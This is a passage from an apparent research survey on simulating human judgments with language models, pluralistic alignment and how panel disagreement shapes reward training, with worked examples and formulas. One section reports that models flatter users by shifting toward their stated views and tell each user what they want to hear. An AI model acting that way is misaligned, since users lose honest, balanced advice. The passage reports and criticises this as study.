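Kolluri and colleagues show how predicting individuals accurately can conflict with matching the distribution of answers. In their example of ten 42-year-old men, five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. Always predicting 1 gives an average accuracy of 0.60 on their measure, while drawing answers from the correct distribution gives 0.54. GPT-4o was more accurate on individuals than the fine-tuned Llama model but further from the human distribution. Consistent with this explanation, its answers varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.154, compared with 0.195 for the Llama model and 0.192 for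 people.

Because the open-weight models sampled their answers from their predicted probabilities, a model with a more realistic spread of answers would lose accuracy even if it had just as much information about each person. The researchers did not score the fine-tuned models' median predictions, so the results do not show whether fine-tuning removed any of that information.

The two measures sometimes improved together. When Kolluri and colleagues trained the Llama model on some versions of an experiment and tested it on others, its individual accuracy rose from 71.0 to 74.2 percent and its distance from the human distribution fell from 0.219 to 0.077. Learning how people generally answer a particular question can improve both measures.

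In BehaviorBench, Huang and colleagues ranked 20 models on individual and distributional predictions. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on psychology experiments, came second on distributions but 18th on individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 came third on individuals and ninth on distributions. On one task, models used people's demographics to predict their answers to a personality survey. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the person's answer 32.4 percent of the time, compared with 24.7 percent for Centaur, but its distribution of answers was about twice as far from the human distribution as Centaur's was. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, ranked in the top three on both targets.

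Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two open-weight models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour. The models' scores improved by 46 to 63 percent on distributions and by 4 to 12 percent on individuals. The researchers suggest that the gains differ because matching a distribution requires only general knowledge of how people respond in a given situation, while predicting individuals also requires knowing how each person differs.

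The percentages are not directly comparable, however, because individual predictions often have less room to improve. Suppose a builder replaces coin tosses with perfect probabilities for the daughter's letter. The error in the expected share falls from 10 points to zero, a 100 percent improvement. The share of wrong individual guesses falls only from 50 to 40 percent, a 20 percent improvement, and cannot fall further without information about the members.

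### A competition with both targets

The 2025 competition on learning from disagreement tested both targets on the same four datasets, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and natural language inference. Teams predicted each item's soft label in Task A and each identified annotator's label in Task B. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the three highest-ranked systems on Task A all predicted individual labels first and then combined them into shares. They take this to suggest that understanding how annotators behave improves predictions generally, which seems to count against Vapnik's principle.

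The results on the irony data are more complicated. The dataset contains 18,778 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. An average of about five annotators, from a pool of 506, labeled each exchange. The table shows the results for some of the teams, and lower scores are better.

| System | Task A: distance from shares | Task B: individual labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 28.9% |
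| PromotionGo | 0.428 | did not enter |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 31.9% |
| BoN Appetite | 0.466 | 41.4% |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 30.0% |
| Most frequent answer | 0.518 | 31.6% |

All but two of the teams in Task A beat its baseline, which predicted the most frequent distribution in the training data for every exchange. In Task B, only the winner, Opt-ICL, did significantly better than always predicting the most frequent label. Opt-ICL used a fine-tuned language model and filled its prompt with as many of the annotator's past labels as possible.

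BoN Appetite got many more individual labels wrong than the baseline but predicted the shares better. PromotionGo tied for first place on the shares without using any information about annotators. Its team trained several models to minimise the competition's distance measure directly and averaged their predictions.

DeMeVa had the opposite problem. It had one of the lowest individual error rates and finished second overall, but only tied for sixth on the irony shares. The system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave GPT-4o ten of an annotator's past labels and took the model's most likely label for the new item. It then counted these labels across annotators to get the shares, which is a form of classify and count. Ignatev, Li and colleagues noticed that models often predicted unanimity on items that looked simple but had divided the annotators. In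 one exchange, a person recalled a time when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and somebody replied, "How old are you?" More than half the annotators found the reply ironic. Taking the most likely label would produce false unanimity even if the model's probabilities were correct, though the model may also have misjudged how people would read the exchange.

The success of the top three systems also gives only limited support for predicting individuals first. Every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new people. The shares came from only a few known annotators per item, and knowing their identities helped for the same reason it did with ten-person juries in jury learning.

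Modelling annotators individually can give worse estimates of how their labels are distributed. In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, an entry in the 2023 competition, Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) trained a model with a separate output for each annotator and used its predictions to estimate the soft labels. A simpler model with one output for everyone had a lower (better) cross-entropy on all four datasets. On the dataset of offensive tweets, which had more than 800 annotators in total, the individual model scored 1.28 and the simpler one 0.61. Many of those annotators had labelled too few tweets for the model to learn their views.

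The individual model also did slightly worse on Arabic tweets that three annotators with different political views had labelled for misogyny. The researchers had expected it to do well there because every annotator had labelled every tweet. They suggest that the dataset was too small, with only 657 training examples.

### Individual predictions and majority labels

An earlier experiment found that predicting individuals' labels could help predict the majority outcome. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, usually three to a post. The researchers compared two versions of BERT. One was trained on the majority labels. The other predicted all 18 annotators' labels and took the majority of the predictions, sharing most of its parameters across annotators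 but using a separate final layer for each.

The version of the model that predicted individual annotators' labels had an F1 score of 59.5 on the majority labels, compared with 57.3 for the version trained on those labels. F1 combines the fraction of actual hate speech that a model finds with the fraction of its hate-speech labels that are correct. One possible reason for the difference is that majority labels can be inconsistent. If different trios of annotators judge two posts containing the same insult, their majorities may disagree even though each annotator treats the insult consistently.

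The benefit depended on how the model represented individuals and how much data it had. Training a separate model for each annotator scored only 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts. On a second dataset, where 82 people had labelled Reddit comments for six emotions, the model with shared parameters did better than the model trained on majority labels for two emotions and worse for four. After the researchers removed people with fewer than about 1,000 labels, it did better for four and worse for two, but the differences were generally small compared with the variation between runs.

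Variation among the predicted labels also predicted real disagreement better than the majority model's confidence did. But on the Gab posts, a model trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well as the one that predicted each annotator's labels, so individual predictions were not necessary for this purpose.

### From 13 people to 267

Individual predictions with many errors can still improve an estimate of what a group wants. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. "Augmented democracy" is the idea that software agents could express people's preferences on many more policies than those people have time to consider. On a public website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from a set of 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio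 Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro.

The researchers fine-tuned several language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then predicted the choices of the other half from demographic details and political orientation. Llama 2 was right about 77 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon 69 to 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The models usually did better than assuming that people always choose policies from the candidate on their own side.

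Gudiño and colleagues measured what the whole group wanted by giving each policy a win rate, the fraction of its comparisons that it won. They took a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, and compared the win rates in this sample with those in the full group. The squared correlation, R², was about 30 percent. They then fine-tuned a model on data from these 13 people and used it to predict the choices of about 50 others. Combining the real and predicted choices raised R² to about 75 percent.

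The improvement was large partly because the original sample was small. Volunteers made an average of 33 choices each, so 13 people would provide about 13 comparisons per policy. With that few, the win rate of a policy that people chose half the time would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The predictions added many more comparisons, and their errors partly cancelled in the totals. With a real sample of 25 percent, the gain in R² was only 7 to 10 points.

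Knowledge of how individuals differed probably contributed little to the gain, since changing which demographic details the model received made little difference to the group result. A language model may already know roughly which policies are popular from its original training, and the 13 volunteers' choices may help it apply that knowledge to this group. The study did not compare the models with a rule that always chose the more popular policy, so we cannot tell from the individual accuracy of 69 to 77 percent how much the models had learned about particular people.

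A high R² also doesn't mean the predicted shares are right. Suppose three policies have true win rates of 40, 50 and 60 percent, and a model predicts 10, 50 and 90 percent. The correlation is perfect, so R² is 100 percent, although two of the predictions are wrong by 30 points. Models that always choose the more likely option could easily exaggerate differences in this way. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using predictions to rank policies by popularity than for using them to estimate how divided people are.

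The experiment also covered only the 267 volunteers, and Gudiño and colleagues do not claim to estimate the preferences of Brazilians generally. The models predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated volunteers more accurately than those of others. Adding more predicted choices would not remove an error that affected most of a group.

An agent that votes on a citizen's behalf must represent that citizen's preferences accurately enough before it can extend their participation, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the Brazilian study. At the accuracy reported in the study, agents would make the wrong choice for their citizens about 23 to 31 percent of the time, even if those mistakes cancelled out in the national result.

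## Distributional pluralism: describing disagreement and acting on it

A man asks an assistant to write a message telling his dying grandmother that her son is doing well, although the son is in prison. Of 100 panel members, 70 would have the assistant write the message and 30 would have it decline to help deceive her. A simulated panel that predicts this split describes the disagreement accurately, but the developer still has to decide what the assistant should do, and need not have it write the message 70 percent of the time.

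### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three ways in which a model can reflect people's differing views.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example on safety grounds. In the grandmother's case, a single reply could explain why many people would send the message and why others would not.

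A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a value. If the man told the assistant to put honesty first, it would decline to write the message and might offer a truthful one.

Distributional pluralism, introduced in the first section, can be written as

P(model gives answer y to prompt x) = share of the population giving answer y to prompt x.

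If the panel is the population, the assistant would write the message in 70 percent of such conversations and decline in 30 percent.

The same paper proposes a jury-pluralistic benchmark, which measures how each member of a jury would score a model's reply and then combines the scores with a welfare function. One family of welfare functions it discusses is

W = { [s(1)^(1−α) + … + s(n)^(1−α)] / n }^(1/(1−α)),

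where s(i) is juror i's score and α sets how much weight goes to the least satisfied jurors. At α = 0, W is the average score. At α = 1, the formula is replaced by the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score. Suppose 70 members score the cheerful message 0.9 and 30 score it 0.2, while everyone gives 0.6 to a warm message that leaves the son out.

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α → ∞ |
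|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful message | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Message that leaves the son out | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

This kind of benchmark does not reward variety. With α at 1 or above, a model choosing between these two replies would score highest by giving everyone the second. The results also depend on whether scores are comparable between people, since one juror's 0.6 may express as much approval as another's 0.9.

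### Four ways to handle the request

| Behaviour | Result of 1,000 such requests | What the developer needs to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Always write the message | 1,000 messages | The majority decision |
| Write it 70 percent of the time | About 700 messages and 300 refusals | The shares |
| Explain the division | 1,000 explanations | Which views have substantial support, and their shares if the reply reports them |
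| Ask which view the user wants | 1,000 questions, then replies to suit | What people with each view would want |

An assistant that always writes the message does what 70 of the 100 members want. If it wrote the message at random 70 percent of the time, it would do what a member wants only 58 percent of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Proportional answers therefore need some justification other than pleasing as many people as possible.

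Predicted shares are useful to an assistant that explains the division. If 97 members would write the message and three would not, presenting the two sides as equals would mislead the user. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has along with its content.

For a single request, the assistant can ask the user which view to follow without knowing the shares. The man could choose between a message that protects his grandmother from the news and one that breaks it gently, but he has already said what he wants. Asking is more useful when a request leaves the choice of view open. If a user wants the assistant to follow one outlook across many requests, the developer needs to know how people with that outlook judge other cases, which requires individual verdicts rather than separate shares for each case.

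A split on one request also doesn't show how members want the assistant to behave over many requests. All 100 might prefer a consistent rule to random refusals, including the 30 who would lose under the rule. A developer considering random refusals should ask the panel about that policy directly.

### The case for answering in proportion

One argument for proportional answers concerns near-ties. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagine two groups of almost equal size that prefer different replies. Standard reward training with no penalty for moving away from the starting model produces a policy that always gives the slightly more popular reply, for reasons the next section covers. If a few people then change their minds and reverse the majority, the policy switches entirely to the other reply.

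Kim and colleagues propose two requirements to prevent this. The first is that the probability of each reply must be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. If that fraction were one half, the assistant would have to decline the grandmother request at least 15 percent of the time. The second limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In the strictest version, a group with 30 percent of the population can never raise the probability of its favourite reply above 30 percent.

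Drawing one person at random and giving that person's first choice, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, satisfies both requirements in full. But it requires knowing people's first choices, which comparisons between pairs of replies may not reveal. For example, half of one panel might rank the cheerful message first, the message without the son second and a refusal third, while the other half has the reverse order. Half of a second panel might rank the message without the son first, the cheerful message second and a refusal third, while the other half again has the reverse order. Every pair of replies splits both panels 50 to 50, yet the cheerful message is the first choice of half the first panel and of nobody on the second. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which first-choice shares are possible given the comparisons, and construct a policy that meets weaker versions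 of their requirements.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 scenarios in which a user seeks advice on a social dilemma with two possible actions. For each scenario, ten people chose the action they thought was better, and 25 models each answered 20 times after being told to commit to one action. When people split evenly, more than 91 percent of a model's replies, on average, recommended the same action.

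A different assistant would usually have given the same advice. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten models from different families, at least 83 percent on average recommended the same action, compared with the 62 percent expected if each model had chosen between two actions by coin toss. If one model advises millions of people and always takes the same side, it nudges all of them in that direction. Taubenfeld and colleagues treat this as a cause for concern but do not argue that assistants should draw their advice from the population's distribution. An assistant could also avoid pushing everyone the same way by explaining how people are divided.

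### Chance, harm and the choice of population

Under a proportional policy, two people could send the same request about a grandmother and get opposite treatment, for no reason either could discover. A user who is refused can also try again. If attempts are independent, three attempts produce the message at least once 97 percent of the time, so the minority's preference would rarely stop a persistent user.

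A supporter can answer that a lottery gives every view some influence, while a consistent majority rule gives the minority none. This defence is stronger when someone sees many outputs together, such as a batch of simulated survey answers or a collection of stories, than when each user sees one reply. Sorensen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They want distributional pluralism for simulating populations, testing surveys before people take them and studying culture, and think it may suit creative work, but they say a developer may need tighter control in settings such as customer support.

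A model that answers in proportion to a population's views also reproduces the harmful ones. If 5 percent of people would answer a question about an ethnic minority with abuse, a model that matched them would give about 50,000 abusive replies if asked that question a million times. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. If two acceptable answers have 60 and 35 percent support, removing the abusive 5 percent raises their shares to 63 and 37 percent. The model then no longer matches the whole population, and somebody has to decide which answers to exclude.

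Unlike a simulation of Californian voters, a general assistant such as ChatGPT also has no obvious population to match. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whom a model should represent. For many open-ended requests, nobody has collected data on how often people give each answer.

As with survey predictions, a close match with a whole population can hide errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two equal-sized groups, one in which 80 percent prefer option A and one in which 20 percent do. A model that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts 50 percent overall, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

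An assistant talking to one person at a time can avoid most of these difficulties by explaining how opinion is divided, although someone still has to define which answers are reasonable. Researchers have studied this approach, called Overton pluralism, less than the alternatives. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 studies by the kind of pluralism they tested and the people they compared models with. They found 18 instances of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and four of Overton pluralism, counting a study more than once if it covered several combinations.

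### Variety across users, flattery in each conversation

An assistant can match a population overall while telling each user what that user wants to hear. Suppose 70 percent of users mention that they approve of kind lies, 30 percent mention that they disapprove, and the assistant agrees with each of them. Across all conversations, it supports the grandmother's message 70 percent of the time, matching the population, but no user encounters the opposing view.

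Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, make this criticism in terms of two distributions. The marginal distribution pools a model's answers across all users, and the conditional distribution covers answers to users who have expressed a particular view. They argue that pluralism also depends on behavior within a conversation, where an assistant should say when its view is one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts between the user's view and others, and change its position in response to reasons rather than pressure. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions, both models moved toward users' views and scored poorly on giving principled reasons for the change.

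The criticism applies most clearly to tests that pool answers or use only neutral prompts. The definition of distributional pluralism covers each prompt separately, including those where the user states an opinion. A developer could therefore add "I think lying to her is wrong" to one version of the request and "I think it is kind" to another, then check whether the assistant's answers shift more than the panel's.

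Steerable pluralism can look like flattery because the assistant adapts to a perspective in both cases. The difference is whether the user asked for that perspective. A user who requests the best argument for kind lies should get it, but a user who mentions approving of them has not asked the assistant to agree.

### How closely models' own answers match people's

In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues reported initial support for the hypothesis that alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. They compared several models' answers to questions from international opinion surveys before and after this training. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and those of Americans rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The distance rose in every comparison except one, on a personality test, which involved two GPT-3 models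 whose relationship was unclear.

A much larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), has since found a similar pattern in nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. Base models assigned higher probabilities to people's actual responses than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, but it grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

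Overconfidence alone did not explain the decline. After post-training, the models' most likely answers matched people's less often than before, which greater certainty alone would not cause. But post-training does not always cause such a decline. Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, predicted people better than its starting model did, even on tasks absent from its training.

The gap described earlier between the percentages a model states and the answers it gives can extend to its most likely answer. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to simulate people from 66 countries and regions, and compared the percentages each model stated with the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37 percent of questions. A developer who tests the stated percentages would therefore often test a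 distribution whose top answer is not the one the model is most likely to give.

Liu and colleagues then mixed the model's own answer probabilities with its stated percentages, choosing weights that preserved its most likely answer while staying close to the stated percentages. Across six models and three datasets, the mixture matched the model's most likely answer 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the stated percentages. However, the total variation distance from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture describes the model more faithfully, but it doesn't make the assistant's replies more varied unless a developer also draws replies from it.

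High scores can also have uninteresting causes. For one of the models Liu and colleagues tested, Mongolia was the second-best match among the 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, and so were the model's stated percentages. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares ten models' answers with those of individual European survey respondents and reports average agreement scores from 0.581 to 0.745. Like other scores based on distance, this one favours middling answers, so it does not test distributional pluralism.

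Training can improve the match. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trained base models on data from more than 40 sources, covering tasks with many valid answers, such as giving opinions, making random draws and writing creative text. Each training example described a task and then gave several outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's answers to different questions. The model learned to predict each output. It did best by spreading probability across the plausible answers when it had only the description, and by adapting to earlier outputs once it had seen some.

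The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from human answers on an international opinion dataset that the researchers kept out of training.

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven such datasets and three models, the method improved on the base model in ten comparisons, matched it in ten and did worse in one. It also raised the probability placed on valid answers from about half in base models to more than 90 percent. However, spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues raise the possibility that producing the best single chat reply conflicts so much with producing a faithful distribution that developers will need a separate model for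 each.

The benefits of training on opinion data extend to some new subjects. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on answer shares from American surveys. On unseen questions, fine-tuning reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Flattening all the model's probabilities by the same factor instead reduced it only to 0.17, because flattening cannot correct the order in which the model ranks answers by likelihood. Training on one topic improved the match on nearly every other topic, with some of the largest gains between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions.

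Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. On new questions, the total variation distance from people's answers fell by 0.07 but was still 0.67. The training also caused the model to cut about a third of its short stories off early and tell jokes without punchlines.

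Longer writing shows a similar gap. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared Harry Potter stories by people and by five open-weight models. It counted a human passage as covered if at least one model passage was close in meaning, as measured by a numerical representation of the text. At the more varied of two settings, the models covered 53 percent of the human passages on average, while an equally large sample of other human writing covered 89 percent. Pooling the models' output did not close the gap. The models mostly missed unusual writing, such as fragmentary prose and stories with characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

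Coverage does not measure whether a model produces each kind of story as often as people do, so even a perfect score would not establish distributional pluralism. The studies of trained models also mostly use multiple-choice surveys and fairly small models. They give good reason to think developers can make a model's survey answers match a population's more closely, but much less reason to expect the same of an assistant's replies to requests like the one about the grandmother.

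## How disagreement enters the reward signal

Reward training turns a panel's verdicts into a score for each reply, and the policy learns to produce replies that score highly. If 60 of 100 members prefer reply A and 40 prefer reply B, a developer can convert that split into rewards in several ways, and these require different predictions from a simulated panel.

| Route | What earns a high reward | Target to predict |
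|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | Being the reply most members prefer | Outcome |
| Soft labels | Being preferred by a larger share of members | Distribution |
| Mean approval | A high average score | Distribution, or just its mean |
| Welfare function | Scores that leave few members badly off | Distribution of scores, and sometimes individual verdicts |
| Distribution over rewards | Depends on how the developer uses the spread | Distribution |
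| Coverage of views | Presenting several views in one reply | Which views have support |

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine learning systems that combine people's preferences, describes training losses as implicit aggregation rules. A developer who chooses a loss, even for technical reasons, also chooses how to settle disagreements.

### Why soft labels do not preserve a split

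Many reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(A) − r(B))]).

If a share p of the panel prefers A, training on soft labels fits a gap of

r(A) − r(B) = ln[p/(1 − p)].

For p = 0.6, the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Putting 0.41 back into the formula returns 60 percent, so the reward model has recorded the split correctly, but the split disappears when the policy trains on those rewards.

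Let π be the probability that the policy gives A. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the average reward is π r(A) + (1 − π) r(B), which rises linearly with π. The best policy therefore always gives A, whether 51 or 99 members prefer it. This produces the sudden switch at near-ties that Kim and colleagues wanted to prevent.

With a penalty of strength b, training maximises

π r(A) + (1 − π) r(B) − b × KL(policy‖starting model),

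where the KL divergence now uses natural logarithms. If the starting model gives A with probability π₀, setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives

ln[π/(1 − π)] = ln[π₀/(1 − π₀)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/b.

Substituting the gap from the soft labels gives

π/(1 − π) = π₀/(1 − π₀) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/b).

Training multiplies the starting odds by the panel's odds raised to the power 1/b. When 60 percent of the panel prefers A, the trained policy gives A this often:

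| Starting share of A | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% | 99% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |

Only one of the nine results matches the panel's split. It requires b to equal 1 and the starting model to give both replies equally often. A starting model that already matched the panel's split would move away from it during training.

Setting b to 1 for every prompt would also preserve mistakes. If 95 percent of people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, a policy that started out equally likely to give either would still give the wrong one 5 percent of the time. At b = 0.1, it would almost never give the wrong answer, but that setting would also nearly eliminate a reply that 40 percent of people prefer.

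Majority labels make the problem worse because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows. If the gap reaches 4 instead of 0.41, a policy with equal starting odds gives A 98 percent of the time even at b = 1. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that reward models trained on soft labels produce smaller gaps than ones trained on majority labels.

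Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call this amplification of majority views preference collapse, a term they take from Xiao and colleagues (2024), who proposed "matching regularization" as a remedy. The algebra above suggests one form such a remedy could take. Suppose the developer replaces the penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Maximising the average reward plus the entropy gives

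ln[π/(1 − π)] = r(A) − r(B),

so the policy gives A 60 percent of the time whatever the starting model did. However, the penalty also helps keep the policy's text fluent. Without it, the reward model itself would have to give every garbled reply a low enough score.

### Reward models that miss the split

The derivation assumes that the reward model has learned the panel's split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early test first released in 2024, found that standard reward models often had not learned it. The researchers obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets of paired replies, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously released only combined labels. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

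Most of these disagreements did not look like annotator mistakes. In a sample the researchers coded by hand, differences over length contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, and errors in the replies contributed to 14 and 24 percent, respectively. Other disagreements arose from prompts that allowed more than one reading. For example, when asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt.

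The researchers then trained reward models on each dataset. One of them predicted HelpSteer2 scores from the annotators' combined ratings. Its scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other. A policy trained on these scores would be rewarded almost as much for taking a side when annotators were split this way as when they agreed.

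Training a Bradley-Terry model on every annotator's label in MultiPref made it less confident overall but no better at separating pairs with a clear winner from pairs that most annotators called a tie. Its average confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on the clear pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on the ties.

### What comparisons leave out

Suppose the members also score each reply from 0 to 1, and their scores are comparable.

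| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from each of 60 members | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Score from each of 40 members | 0 | 0.6 |
| Members who prefer this reply | 60 | 40 |
| Mean score | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.6 |

A majority picks A, but B has the higher mean score and is much better for the worst-off members. Soft labels from comparisons also favour A, because they record that 60 people prefer it but not that those people like B nearly as much. A builder who wants to maximise the mean score therefore needs scores, however many people take part in the comparisons.

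The winner under the Bradley-Terry model can also depend on which other replies people see. Adding a third reply, C, can give B a higher reward than A even though 60 of 100 members still prefer A to B. This happens if those 60 rank C last, the other 40 rank it between B and A, and people compare every pair equally often. A then wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the other replies. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 70 percent, so the model gives B the higher reward.

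This happens because the fitted rewards must reproduce each reply's total number of wins. Ranking options by total wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each position in a voter's ranking. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) credits Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) with showing that Bradley-Terry training implicitly applies this rule when hidden factors, such as who is judging, affect people's preferences.

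### Mean approval and a randomly chosen member

A developer with a simulated panel could reward each reply with its predicted share of acceptances. Another could draw one member at random each time the policy produces a reply, and use that member's predicted verdict as the reward. The second method seems to give dissenters more influence, but the expected reward is the same. If v(i, y) is member i's verdict on reply y, then

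Σ π(y) × [v(1, y) + … + v(n, y)]/n = [Σ π(y) v(1, y) + … + Σ π(y) v(n, y)]/n,

where each sum runs over all possible replies. The left side is the policy's expected reward from mean approval, and the right side is its expected reward from a random member. They are equal for every policy, so the same policy is best under both, with or without a penalty for leaving the starting model.

Using a randomly drawn verdict as the reward gives the same average reward as mean approval, but adds noise. A reply that 60 percent of members accept always receives 0.6 under mean approval. Under the random method it receives 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.49, so training would need more samples to learn the same thing.

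Predicting individuals can therefore change the best policy only if the developer does something other than average the predictions equally. The developer could give some members more weight, which reversed the vote on the daughter's letter in an earlier example. The developer could also make sure the prompt identifies the user's group. A policy rewarded with that user's predicted verdict can then learn to give A to one group and B to the other, which would satisfy all 100 people instead of 60. The remaining option is to combine the scores non-linearly, as many welfare functions do.

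Normalising rewards within a group, a common technical step, can make the combination non-linear without anyone intending it. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared two training methods, one of which was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy produces several replies to a prompt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

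Suppose a group contains one copy each of A and B from the table above. With mean scores of 0.60 and 0.66, normalising gives A −1 and B +1, so training favours B. Now suppose one random member scores both replies. Someone from the larger group gives scores of 1.0 and 0.7, which become +1 for A and −1 for B. Someone from the smaller group gives 0 and 0.6, which become −1 and +1. The average result for A is

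0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2,

so training favours A. Normalising has erased how strongly each member feels and turned the mean into a majority vote. A developer who uses GRPO should therefore average the members' scores before normalising if the mean is the intended rule.

Rewarding mean approval also trains the policy to favour one reply, even when several are widely acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Each prompt had three replies and was judged by three people, who could accept as many replies as they liked. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two replies won majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one reply that most judges accepted. The paper illustrates this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957,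 when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence of distinct local perspectives than it may seem. Participants accepted 65 percent of the replies they judged. If each judgment had been random and independent, with a 65 percent chance of acceptance, at least two replies would still have won majority support on about 80 percent of prompts. The study does show that people often accept more than one reply, which a forced comparison would hide.

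### Welfare functions

The previous section gave a family of welfare functions with a parameter α that controls how much weight goes to the least satisfied members. If 60 percent of members give a reply a score of s and 40 percent give it t, the formula becomes

W = [0.6 × s^(1−α) + 0.4 × t^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 1, it becomes s^0.6 × t^0.4. The two replies then score as follows.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α → ∞ |
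|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

B wins throughout, by a small margin at α = 0 and a large one once the function gives extra weight to dissatisfied members. When α is 1 or more, a single score of 0 makes the result 0, even if the other 99 members give the reply full marks. One careless rating or bad prediction could therefore reduce a reply's result to 0, so a developer using such a function might set the lowest possible score slightly above zero.

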